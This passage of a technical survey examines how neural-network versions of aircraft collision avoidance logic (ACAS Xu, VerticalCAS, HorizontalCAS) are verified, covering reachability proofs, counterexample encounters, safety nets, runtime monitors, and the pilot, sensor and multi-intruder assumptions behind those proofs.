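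In a final experiment, Julian and Kochenderfer tested how late the system can start. If two intruders are present, for example, the ownship may have to ignore one of them for a while. They removed a circle around the ownship from the starting states, so that encounters could begin anywhere outside it. The circle's centre is $v_{\text{own}}t$ ahead of the ownship and its radius is $v_{\text{own}}t + 2{,}000$ ft. An NMAC was reachable with $t$ at 20 seconds, but the proof succeeded with $t$ at 24 seconds. The 24-second circle extends 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft behind it, so the guarantee covers an intruder that the system has ignored until the intruder reaches that boundary.

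### Why a failed proof does not show danger

The equal-speed test failed because of an intruder whose behavior no real aircraft could match. Like the enlarged regions in the safeable queries, the extra states can cause false alarms but can't invalidate a successful proof.

The failure alone doesn't show whether an aircraft could fly every step of the path to an NMAC, so the safety of VerticalCAS at δ = 6 is unknown under those limits.

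The failure with position errors looks more serious. A sensor error can change from one second to the next, so in practice a network could receive a position that calls for a left turn and then one that calls for a right turn. To find out whether this leads to an NMAC, someone would need to find a specific encounter and simulate it.

### Working backwards from an NMAC

One way to find such encounters is to work backward from the NMAC to the states that could have led to it. Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the 45 prototype networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They covered the full range of speeds and directions, whereas earlier closed-loop studies of those networks had covered only small sets of starting states.

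One method first changes the system so that it rounds the state before running a network. For example, it moves each position to the nearest point on a grid, so every state in the box around that point gets the same advisory. A computer can find that advisory by running the network once, without a solver. The network's size and design therefore hardly matter, and solvers' rounding errors are no longer a concern.

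The search starts with the 500 ft circle at the moment when vertical separation is lost. Bak and Tran divided all the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout. For each group, the search repeats these steps:

1. Calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. With a fixed turn rate the motion is linear in position and velocity, so this calculation is exact.
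2. Run the networks on every rounded state in that set, and keep only the states in which the network gives the advisory that the ownship then followed.
3. If no states remain, this group of collisions can't happen. If the aircraft were more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path to an NMAC. Otherwise, go back another second.

A path found this way exists in the rounded system, but the original networks may behave differently. Bak and Tran therefore reran the encounter from each starting state with the original networks, and if no NMAC occurred, they made the grid finer. They prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or an NMAC in the original system.

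The search found NMACs in the original system within a minute. These are the four that they describe in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happens | Final distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow | 309 |
| 114 | 1,100 | The network turns the ownship back into the intruder's path | 254 |
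| 964 | 1,198 | The network keeps advising right turns until vertical separation is lost | 498.5 |
| 111 | 390 | The network switches from weak left to strong right late in the encounter | under 500 |

The second encounter is the most worrying because the system causes the NMAC. From the published starting state, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 ft apart if the ownship had flown straight. Designers often judge a collision avoidance system by how many NMACs it prevents overall, and Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on that measure while causing some new ones.

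In this encounter, though, the intruder flies at about 650 knots, close to the speed of sound at sea level, and the ownship at 68 knots. The third encounter is a near miss only 1.5 ft inside the puck, so the proof fails narrowly.

The fourth is the hardest to dismiss because the speeds are plausible for a small drone and an aeroplane: the ownship is flying at 66 knots and the intruder at 231 knots. The advisory changes just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and its bearing jumps from −180° to 180°. The direction barely changes, but the two numbers are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this probably caused the NMAC. The HorizontalCAS networks in the reachability study use forward and sideways distances, which don't have this jump.

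Bak and Tran made the test as easy as possible for the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship immediately turns at exactly the advised rate. This makes the counterexamples stronger, because a slow pilot or a bad measurement cannot explain them. But Bak and Tran report no test of the same encounters with the score table, so the counterexamples do not show that compression caused the problem, despite the paper's title. In the first encounter, at least, the system's limited range is a likelier cause than the networks.

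The same easy assumptions weaken the paper's proofs. When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, the rounded system passed all 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But they check for NMACs only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at a combined 2,400 ft/s cross the puck in 0.42 seconds, so an NMAC could begin and end between checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to all times. The gaps between checks don't undermine the HorizontalCAS proof, which has a margin of 546 ft. At a combined 385 ft/s, the distance between the aircraft can shrink by at most 193 ft in the half-second to the nearest check.

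Teuber and colleagues also object that a proof about rounded inputs only covers a substitute for the real system. That is true of the networks as published, but if an aircraft rounded its inputs in exactly the same way, the proof would apply to the system on board. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification. The advice would probably be slightly worse, since rounding to a 250 ft grid removes some differences that matter.

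For the speeds HorizontalCAS assumes, their method proved the rounded prototype networks safe in 60.6 seconds, which they compare with the 227 processor-hours for HorizontalCAS. Their computer had 128 virtual processors, so the search may have used as much as 2.2 processor-hours. That would be about a hundredth of the processor time for HorizontalCAS, but the proof allows no variation in the turns.

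Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in an NMAC. In all of those, the intruder was flying faster than 927 ft/s, so the simulations missed the encounter at 390 ft/s. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one encounter in 21 million ended in an NMAC.

### The closed-loop benchmark in 2025 and 2026

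VerticalCAS is also one of twelve test problems in a yearly competition for tools that verify a controller together with the system it controls. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller task than the one in Julian and Kochenderfer's proof. The intruder starts between 129 and 133 ft below the ownship with τ at 25 seconds, and the ownship is descending at one of four rates. The tool must show that the aircraft remain more than 100 ft apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. The benchmark lets the pilot choose between several accelerations, but a tool is allowed to use just the middle one or the worst one.

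These are the results for CORA, each of which took less than 0.2 seconds:

| Ownship's descent rate (ft/s) | Pilot uses the middle acceleration | Pilot uses the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The violations provide little information about the networks. If the ownship starts 129 ft above the intruder and descends at 25.5 ft/s, even the strongest acceleration in the benchmark (g/3) leaves it only 99.5 ft above after two seconds, so no controller could pass at that rate or at 28.5 ft/s. At 22.5 ft/s with the worst acceleration, a better controller could have passed, because CL1500 followed by SCL1500 would have kept the aircraft 101 ft apart.

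None of the violations is an NMAC either. After ten seconds τ is still 15, so the aircraft are far apart horizontally whenever they come within 100 ft vertically. The competition is designed to compare tools, so its results shouldn't count for or against the safety of VerticalCAS. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) kept the same twelve problems in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, and four tools took part.

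The ten-second limit reflects the same build-up of errors as in OVERT. Because of this build-up, *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a drug-delivery controller, describes closed-loop verifiers as fundamentally limited to finite periods. Julian and Kochenderfer avoided the limit by using a fixed list of cells. Their errors also spread, but because the list is finite, the set of reachable cells can stop changing, and the proof then holds for all time.

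### Whole encounters or single decisions

The safeable method and the two reachability methods address related questions about different networks, so their results can't be compared directly. The methods also require different things from the engineer.

| | Safeable regions | Forward reachability | Backward reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer must supply | formulas for the regions, and an argument that safeable decisions lead to a safe encounter | limits on one second of motion, and a grid of cells | exact equations of motion, and a rule for rounding the state |
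| Work on the networks | 42,032 solver queries | 52 million queries (vertical) or 14.8 billion (horizontal) | running the networks on rounded states |
| The pilot's response | any that complies, within the upper limits | within δ of a nominal value | exactly the nominal value |
| If the check succeeds | no NMAC from any state with a safeable advisory, if the other premises hold | no NMAC from any starting state on the grid | no NMAC for the rounded system at the one-second checks |
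| If the check fails | the network gives an advisory that the system may be unable to correct | unknown | a real NMAC in the model, once the original networks reproduce it |

A network can fail the safeable check and still pass a forward analysis, because the forward analysis can leave out states that the aircraft never reaches with the network in control. For example, if a network always alerts by τ = 20, the aircraft may never reach a state at τ = 7 where the network wrongly advises COC.

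The forward proof is narrower because its vertical analysis assumes that every intruder enters at the edge of the grid, either 40 seconds away or 3,000 ft above or below. It doesn't cover an intruder that the sensors first detect ten seconds away and 500 ft above. The safeable method covers that case if some advisory is still safeable when the intruder is detected.

Forward reachability is easier to apply to new kinds of motion because it needs bounds for only one second of flight. Julian and Kochenderfer could therefore use it for turns without working out a formula for the whole manoeuvre. However, every additional variable multiplies the number of cells. Adding the intruder's vertical rate to VerticalCAS, in 43 bands like the ownship's, would mean 28 million cells and, at the same time per query, about 240 processor-hours, which is feasible. Adding just ten bands for each aircraft's speed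 to HorizontalCAS would mean 7.4 billion cells and almost 23,000 processor-hours, and using finer cells to handle nearly equal speeds would take even longer.

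## Requiring exact agreement with the score table

All the methods so far evaluate a network by where its advice takes the aircraft, so they depend on a model of aircraft motion. Engineers don't need this model if they treat the score table as the requirement and check only whether the network gives the table's advisory in every stored state.

The tables for the real ACAS X are part of a published standard. EUROCAE, the European standards body, describes the algorithms at a high enough level for manufacturers to choose their own programming language and hardware. If a product always gives the same advisory as the table, its manufacturer can argue that simulations of the table count as evidence for the product. A manufacturer can't make this argument for a network that matches the table in 98% of states, because the other 2% may be the states that matter most.

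### How a safety net works

Training alone rarely makes a small network match its table everywhere. Engineers can correct the remaining errors with a *safety net*, a stored list of the cases that the network gets wrong:

1. They train the network on the whole table. They hold nothing back for testing, because the aim is to memorise the table.
2. They compare the network with the table over all the inputs.
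3. Wherever the two differ, they store the input and the table's advisory.
4. In flight, the system looks up the current input in the store. If it finds an entry, it uses the stored advisory, and otherwise it runs the network.

The combined system agrees with the table wherever the comparison in step 2 was complete, however inaccurate the network is. A less accurate network needs a bigger store, which in the extreme case would hold the entire table.

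This also makes verification easier. If the verifier can't determine whether the network agrees with the table in some region, the engineers can put that region in the store, which only takes more memory. In a proof of a safety property, an undecided region leaves a gap.

### Agreement proved over boxes

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed a safety net for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu. The table's grid divides the input space into boxes with a stored state at each corner. For each box $l$, they require

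$$\text{decisions}_N(l) \subseteq \text{decisions}_T(l).$$

The left side is the set of advisories the network gives anywhere in the box, and the right side is the set the table gives at the corners. If every corner has COC, the network must give COC throughout the box. If some corners have COC and others have strong left, the network may give either at any point inside.

Damour and colleagues fixed τ at zero, the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s, leaving 304,000 boxes over distance, bearing and relative heading. DeepPoly, a fast verifier that bounds a network's outputs, checked every box in about 15 minutes per network, either proving the property or returning "unknown". Reluplex and another solver, Planet, then took 48 to 63 hours per network on the undecided boxes. The undecided boxes were mostly where the table advises a turn, because several advisories have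 nearly equal scores there.

Letting both speeds vary would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million. At the same pace, the solvers would need eight to ten months for each network. Damour and colleagues defend the fixed speeds as the worst case "most of the time", since slower aircraft usually get similar advisories. This is a reason to expect the safety net to work at other speeds, but it doesn't prove it.

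The two selected designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of states. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a network that always gave COC (clear of conflict) would match the table in 95% of states beyond 10,000 ft. Agreement was lower at short range, where the table mostly advises strong turns.

Damour and colleagues say the combined system's outputs exactly match the table's, which is slightly too strong. About 13% of the boxes have more than one advisory at their corners, and the network can place the border between advisories anywhere inside those boxes. If an area with a single advisory is only one grid point wide, every box around that point contains several advisories. The network could then give the wrong advisory at the grid point itself and still pass.

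### Agreement checked at grid points

Christensen and colleagues replaced the solver with a simpler check that runs the network on every stored state and compares the result with the table. They built safety nets for HorizontalCAS, which has 2.2 million stored states, and VerticalCAS, which has 36.5 million.

They also looked for the network design that would make the whole system smallest. They compared ReLU with LeakyReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through, and GELU, which replaces ReLU's sharp bend with a smooth curve. They varied the number of hidden layers from 2 to 7 and the units per layer from 25 to 200, and trained each design either to reproduce all the scores or only to pick the winning advisory.

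ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. For small networks, training on the winner alone cut the median share of states in the store to a tenth or less. These are the final systems:

| System | States the networks get right | Networks (MiB) | Store (MiB) | Total (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 | 1.54 | 4.76 |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 | 221.40 | 222.83 |

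Christensen and colleagues report a size reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical system. They compare both with the 4 GiB needed for the real ACAS X table, which neither system reproduces. At four bytes per score, the tables they compressed take up about 41 MiB for the horizontal system and 1.2 GiB for the vertical, so the reductions are roughly ninefold and sixfold.

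Even that comparison favors the safety nets, because they keep only the winning advisory and discard the scores. A list of the winning advisories in grid order, with one byte per state, would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding safety nets, agree with the table at the same points and don't need a network.

Much of the problem is the storage format, which uses about 280 bytes for each VerticalCAS entry. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the vertical system to 20 MiB. But half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories, so the plain list could shrink to 17 MiB. The network would clearly save memory only if the store became smaller still. Recording each state's grid position as a single whole number, for instance, could reduce the total to about 5 MiB.

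The full ACAS Xa grid would have about 32 times as many states for each previous advisory. If the error rate and storage format stayed the same, the store would grow to about 7 GiB, larger than the table it was meant to replace. Christensen and colleagues warn that the sizes they report are not estimates for a production system.

### Between the grid points

Sensor readings rarely fall exactly on a grid point. The system that Christensen and colleagues built rounds each reading to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs that they have checked. The advisory is then correct for the rounded state, which may differ noticeably from the actual state.

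Suppose the ownship is level and τ is 20 seconds. An intruder 1,370 ft above is descending at 68.5 ft/s, so both aircraft will be at the same altitude when they meet. The nearest grid values are 1,250 ft and 70 ft/s, which would put the intruder 150 ft below the ownship then, outside the puck. The system may well alert anyway, because the table allows for random changes in vertical rate. The altitude grid is also finer at small separations. Still, checking the grid points doesn't show that the advice suits the real encounter.

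The horizontal grid has bearing steps of 9°, so an intruder 10,000 ft away could be almost 800 ft to one side of the position the system uses.

Damour and colleagues' proof covers every reading inside a box, so they don't need to round. Their method allows the network's advisory to vary near the borders between advisories. The rounded system allows no variation at the stored states, but rounding discards the aircraft's exact positions between those states.

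It is also unclear what agreement with the table means between stored states. Christensen and colleagues say that the original systems interpolate scores, whereas Julian and colleagues say that the ACAS Xu table used the nearest stored state. Rounding reproduces the table's behaviour if lookup uses the nearest state. With interpolation, however, an advisory can have the best score inside a box without having it at any corner, as in the earlier COC example. A network that gave COC there would match the interpolated table but fail the box check.

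One advantage of rounding is that Bak and Tran's backward search works on systems that round their inputs. Engineers could use it to look for whole encounters in which the system with its safety net allows an NMAC. Christensen and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Exact compression without a network

Boniol and colleagues reproduce the winning advisories exactly without a network. They write each stored state of ACAS Xu as 30 bits and represent the table as a *binary decision diagram*, a chart of yes-or-no questions about those bits. Branches that would continue identically are merged, which saves a lot of space because large areas of the table have the same advisory. Each 944 MB table shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, compared with about 90 MB for a plain list at one byte per state.

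They tested the generated program against every entry in the corresponding table. On four small embedded processors, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average to produce an advisory, while the prototype networks took 72 to 514 microseconds. If agreement at the grid points is the only requirement, a manufacturer seems to have little reason to choose a network and a safety net instead.

A network's main advantage is that it can reproduce the scores, which ACAS X uses to handle uncertain positions and several intruders. Suppose the sensors produce two estimates of the state, with weights of 60% and 40%. In the first state COC scores 1 point more than CL1500, and in the second CL1500 scores 10 points more than COC. CL1500's weighted average score is therefore 3.4 points higher. A system that stores only the winners would have to choose COC, because COC wins in the state with the greater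 weight.

The decision diagrams have this limitation, and Boniol and colleagues say that the diagrams handle only one intruder. The safety nets from Christensen and colleagues must have it too, because the store contains no scores and the networks learned only which advisory has the best score. Their "100% correct" result therefore applies only to the advisory in a single, exactly known state, not to everything that ACAS X does with the table.

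### Copying the table's mistakes

A network that agrees perfectly with the table also repeats all of its unsafe advice, and the comparison with run 13 found many entries with such advice. A safety net can also make a system worse, because if the network gives a safe advisory where the table gives an unsafe one, the safety net treats the network's advisory as an error and replaces it with the table's.

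Julian and colleagues show two simulated encounters in which a system that always gives the ACAS Xu table's advisory has an NMAC and the networks avoid it. In one encounter, the networks alert seven seconds earlier, and in the other they turn the ownship in the opposite direction. The researchers attribute such improvements to the networks' smoother behaviour between grid points.

Exact agreement therefore shows that a compressed version is faithful to the table, but not that it prevents collisions. Supporters of the requirement can reply that the table has its own safety case. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares a changed version of ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. If a compressed version always behaves like the table, engineers don't have to repeat that work. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems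 using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) set out a certification argument for the ACAS Xu safety net that uses the table as the formal specification.

This is a good argument for the real tables if the compressed version also preserves the scores and the system's in-flight corrections. Otherwise, the simulations tested a different system. They also measure risk across many encounters, so they can support a claim that ACAS X is safer than TCAS, but they can't rule out every NMAC. VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are research systems with no comparable safety case, so agreement with their tables only demonstrates the method.

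The table may also violate properties that engineers expect to hold. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten ACAS Xu properties on the tables themselves and found that properties 5 and 7 each failed for two previous advisories. In the case of property 7, the table sometimes calls for a strong turn despite a large vertical separation. If the table is the requirement, that turn is correct, and an engineer who disagrees has to change the table.

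They also report that properties 1 and 2 fail. Those properties are about scores, which the diagrams don't store, so the diagrams must have been used to check something else. Property 8 holds in the table, which is consistent with the earlier finding that the prototype network had departed from the table.

In *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, Perotto (2024) objects to using the table as a standard because it forces continuous measurements onto an artificial grid and considers only one intruder. He proposes learning a better policy instead. A rule of exact agreement would exclude any policy that improved on the table until someone revised the table.

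### Blocking unsafe advisories in flight

A *runtime monitor* also protects against network errors, but it compares each advisory with a verified region instead of the table. Jeannin and colleagues had suggested checking advisories in flight, and Jeannin (2016) gave a workshop talk on the idea, *Runtime Verification of Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. A monitor based on safeable regions could work like this:

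1. The network scores the advisories that the transition rules permit.
2. The monitor puts the current positions and speeds into the formula for each advisory's safeable region.
3. The pilot receives the highest-scoring advisory that passes.

The formulas need only basic arithmetic, so no solver has to run in flight. The monitor enforces premise 2 of the safeable argument, that the system gives a safeable advisory whenever one is available. The network could be badly wrong without breaking that premise, but the argument still needs the other two premises to hold.

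A monitor also avoids some problems with checking a network in advance. It can switch from climbing to descending exactly where the two regions meet, which no trained network is likely to do. It can also use the measured closing speed, which the VerticalCAS networks don't receive, instead of assuming an infinitely wide puck.

In the earlier example of two level aircraft at the same altitude, with τ at 5 seconds, the monitor would reject another COC and forward CL1500 or DES1500, whichever has the better score.

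When τ is 4 seconds, no permitted advisory is safeable, so the monitor has nothing to choose from. The designers need a separate rule for this case, which the safeable proof doesn't provide. They could let the network's advisory through, but it might turn the ownship towards the intruder. They could also give COC, as the table does when an NMAC is unavoidable, but a pilot who responds strongly might still escape.

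Another option is to choose the advisory that gives the largest separation for a pilot who does the minimum. If the intruder is 10 ft above, such a pilot passes 86 ft below it after DES1500 or 66 ft above it after CL1500, assuming the strongest permitted corrections. The advisory would therefore be DES1500, and a slightly stronger response would then avoid the NMAC. This seems the most sensible of the three options, but it has no guarantee.

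*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a related method that adds a correction step to the network. The method guarantees that all 45 ACAS Xu prototype networks satisfy whichever of the ten properties apply to them, provided that at every input some output satisfies all the relevant constraints. The ten properties meet this condition, but a rule that every advisory must be safeable does not, because at some inputs no advisory is safeable.

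| | Safety net | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reference for a correct advisory | the score table | the safeable region |
| What it needs in flight | a store of the network's errors | formulas, positions and speeds |
| What it guarantees | agreement with the table on the inputs checked | a safeable advisory whenever one is available |
| Unsafe entry in the table | copies it | blocks it if another advisory is safeable |
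| No safeable advisory | gives the table's advisory | needs a separate rule |

A manufacturer can't promise exact agreement with the table and also let a monitor override it. Overrides would be rare, at most 0.14% of stored states in run 13, but each one would depart from the standard. Engineers could instead use the same formulas to correct the table before compressing it, and require exact agreement with the corrected version. They would have to repeat the simulations, because the original safety case wouldn't cover the corrected table.

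## What the proofs assume about pilots, sensors and other aircraft

At best, a verified network or a monitor gives the pilot a safeable advisory. Whether the aircraft then miss each other depends on conditions that the proofs assume: the pilot complies, the measured positions are correct, and there is only one intruder, which moves as the model allows. All of these conditions fail in ordinary flying, some of them often.

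### Pilots who respond late, weakly or the wrong way

In 2002 two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS issued a descend advisory to DHL Flight 611 and a climb advisory to Bashkirian Airlines Flight 2937. The DHL crew complied, but the Bashkirian crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. According to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), the aircraft would have separated if both crews had followed their advisories, but the rules at the time did not make clear whether TCAS or the controller took precedence. Pilots must now give priority to the TCAS advisory.

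A simplified encounter shows how much vertical separation depends on the other crew. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, τ is 10 seconds and the ownship receives DES1500. Any aircraft that manoeuvres accelerates vertically at g/4 until it reaches 1,500 ft/min. The table gives the vertical separation at τ = 0.

| What the other aircraft does | Crews react at once (ft) | Crews react after 5 s (ft) |
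|---|---|---|
| Climbs | 422 | 172 |
| Stays level | 211 | 86 |
| Descends | 0 | 0 |

A proof for a level intruder covers only the middle row. Überlingen belongs in the bottom row, where the ownship's perfect compliance achieves nothing.

Radar recordings show that pilots often comply poorly with resolution advisories (RAs), TCAS's instructions to manoeuvre. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined a year of data from the busiest European airspace using two methods. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical rate after eight seconds with the required rate. The adjusted method gives the pilot five seconds to react, then requires an acceleration of g/4, and accepts a manoeuvre still under way.

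| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method (1,032 advisories) | Adjusted method (894 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Timing explains most of the "opposite" responses. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 ft/min when TCAS issues a level-off advisory, and the pilot responds five seconds later with an acceleration of g/4, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 ft/min eight seconds after the advisory. The strict method can classify this as an opposite response.

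Even by the adjusted method, pilots followed fewer than a third of the instructions to climb or descend. Compliance was lowest among aircraft in level flight. Of 38 that received such an instruction, two followed it and 24 showed no measurable response. The sample is small and the radar data update only every four seconds, but the result is worrying because worked examples usually start with an aircraft in level flight.

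American data are similar. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached just 400 ft/min in the right direction within 15 seconds. Pilots responded in 56% of 80,955 encounters. The response rate fell to 29% when the advisory opposed the aircraft's current climb or descent, and to 7% when the aircraft was also approaching one of two parallel runways.

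Not every ignored advisory is dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of American advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 ft of altitude. Pilots may also decline an advisory if they can see the intruder and keep clear of it. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots in which the main reason for not following an advisory was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft (45% of cases). However, Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where sightings should be rarer.

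The theorems remain true, but they apply to fewer encounters. Even a pilot whom the adjusted method counts as "following" may have waited five seconds, which violates the immediate-response assumption in the VerticalCAS regions. Adding a delay to the model covers slow pilots, but not pilots who never respond.

Safeable regions also depend on the pilot obeying the correction, because the correction is what makes a safeable advisory acceptable. The evidence on whether pilots do so is thin. In the European data, 29 of the second advisories called for a climb or a descent, and by the strict method pilots responded to 18 of them too weakly or in the wrong direction.

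Engineers can relax the assumption by giving the pilot less to do. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow advisories accurately. An automatic response would come much closer to the nominal trajectory, but the proof would then depend on that equipment working. Training could also help, since *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots train for advisories that cross the intruder's altitude only about 30% of the time.

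### Positions and speeds that the system only estimates

A transponder reports altitude in steps of 25 or 100 ft. The system calculates range from the time a reply takes to arrive, and bearing from differences in the received signal. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues note that errors in bearing are correlated over time, so averaging a few readings may not remove them. Satellite-based position reports can improve the estimate, but the system has to check them against transponder replies first.

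Small errors quickly shrink a safe region. With a level ownship, CL1500 and a τ of 10 seconds, the intruder had to be less than 111 ft above the ownship for the advisory to be safe. If the reported altitude may be 50 ft too low and the intruder may be climbing 5 ft/s faster than estimated, each error lowers that limit by 50 ft, so the intruder's measured altitude must be less than 11 ft above the ownship's.

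Uncertainty can also leave the system with no advisory that is guaranteed to be safeable. For example, when two aircraft are level, τ is 5 seconds and the previous advisory was COC, CL1500 is unsafeable if the intruder is 18 to 87 ft above the ownship, and DES1500 is unsafeable if it is 18 to 87 ft below. If the intruder could be anywhere within 50 ft of the ownship's altitude, neither advisory is safeable throughout that range, although at least one is safeable at each altitude in it. At 6 seconds, both would be safeable throughout the range, so the system has to alert earlier when the intruder's altitude is uncertain.

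ACAS X averages the scores over several estimates of the state, whereas the solver queries check one state at a time. The average can favour an advisory that the network would not give at any of the estimates, just as interpolating between two stored states can produce a COC that neither state gives. An engineer could check this average by putting several copies of the network into one query, because a weighted average with fixed weights is linear. With five estimates, the query would contain 625 ReLUs for the later VerticalCAS networks, or 1,350 for the larger ones in the safe-region study. A monitor could instead test the final advisory against every state within the error limits.

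The proofs do not help with an aircraft that the sensors miss. Gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder, so the system needs radar or cameras to find them.

### Intruders that manoeuvre

It is reasonable to assume straight flight over short periods, but advisories often appear when an aircraft is about to stop flying straight. In the European data, 65% of first advisories were instructions to level off. TCAS typically gives this instruction when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level. The crew was already going to level off, so the straight-line prediction produces an unnecessary alert, which is a nuisance rather than a danger.

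The danger arises when a level intruder starts to manoeuvre. If it begins to descend just as the ownship obeys DES1500, the result is the one shown in the bottom row of the earlier table, even though neither pilot has disobeyed an advisory.

Julian and Kochenderfer computed the VerticalCAS table for an intruder that may accelerate at up to g/8 in either direction, but their vertical proof does not cover these accelerations. The game from Cleaveland and colleagues allows them within limits, and a larger reachability analysis could too.

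### More than one intruder

Encounters with several aircraft are rare. Michalski and Drozdowski found none among 1,084 encounters. Londner and Moss report that about 0.3% of more than 550,000 American recordings, or roughly 1,650, involved three or more aircraft. There were fewer separate encounters than recordings, because each aircraft that receives an advisory produces its own recording.

ACAS X scores every advisory against each intruder separately, then chooses the advisory whose lowest score is highest. The following example uses invented scores for one intruder above the ownship and one below it.

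| | Climb | Descend | COC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against the intruder above | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Score against the intruder below | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Lower of the two | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

With two intruders present, the system can give "clear of conflict" (COC) even when either intruder alone would have triggered a manoeuvre. A proof that the network never gives COC in either single-intruder encounter would not rule this out.

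Safe regions extend easily to several intruders. If following one advisory to the end avoids each intruder separately, it avoids all of them. Safeable regions don't combine this way. CL1500 might be safeable against one intruder because the system can strengthen the climb, and against another because the system can reverse the climb. The ownship can't do both, so a proof for several intruders must show that a single correction works against all of them.

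### When both aircraft have a system

Two systems that choose independently might both issue climb advisories. TCAS and ACAS X avoid this by making the aircraft with the lower transponder address the leader. The leader picks its advisory first and sends the other aircraft a restriction, such as "do not climb". The other aircraft's system then adds a large penalty to every advisory that breaks the restriction.

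The straight-intruder regions can be too pessimistic when the aircraft coordinate. Suppose the intruder is 50 ft above at τ = 5, and the leader's restriction allows the ownship only to climb. CL1500 is then unsafeable against a level intruder. But if the intruder descends while the ownship climbs, and each moves 118 ft (the gain from the fastest permitted strengthening), they cross and end up 186 ft apart.

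The follower cannot use the network's first choice if the restriction forbids it, so a proof must cover the best permitted advisory under each possible restriction. The benefit of coordination also disappears if the other crew ignores its advisory, as happened at Überlingen.

Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, such as each to its own right, but in an overtaking encounter they should turn in opposite directions. The best choice is less clear when their paths cross. ACAS Xu uses a second table to select the coordination message, so developers of a neural version would have to verify or keep that table too.

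In the European data, both aircraft received an advisory in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters. The intruder is therefore usually not responding to an advisory of its own, so a proof that assumes an uncoordinated intruder remains useful.

### Changes made after the network has scored the advisories

The restriction from another aircraft is one of several penalties that ACAS X applies to advisories in flight. Others discourage descents near the ground or adapt the advisories to the type of aircraft. ACAS X chooses the pilot's advisory after applying these penalties, so a proof about the network's raw output may concern a different advisory from the one the pilot receives.

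A fixed cost is easy to include in a query. If the system subtracts $c_a$ from the score of advisory $a$, the solver compares $s_a - c_a$ instead of $s_a$, and the comparison is still linear. But every combination of costs needs its own set of queries. The regions also change when descents are unavailable, since an advisory that was safeable only because the system could later order a descent no longer is.

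TCAS issues no advisories near the ground. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on a simulator for conflict-detection research, notes that TCAS therefore gives little help with runway incursions. In its analysis of a bill called the ALERT Act, the NTSB, the US accident investigator, lists a recommendation that the Federal Aviation Administration study whether ACAS Xa could alert at lower altitudes. While advisories are withheld near the ground, a theorem that the network always alerts in time does not guarantee that the pilot hears an alert there.

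### Rounding errors and proofs that a computer can check

Solvers model a network with real-number arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer rounds every result. In single precision, for example, the spacing between numbers near 100 million is 8, so adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network adds thousands of products, so two computers that add them in different orders can produce slightly different scores.

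Such differences matter only when two advisories nearly tie, but near-ties are common in these tables. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these differences can be exploited in practice. They searched for inputs that contradict a verifier's robustness claims and built networks that cause a verifier to return wrong results.

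A safety margin closes the gap on the aircraft's side. Suppose that analysis of the on-board program shows that each computed score is within $\eta$ of its exact value. A forbidden advisory $f$ can then win in flight only if its exact score satisfies

$$s_f \ge s_a - 2\eta \quad \text{for every other permitted advisory } a.$$

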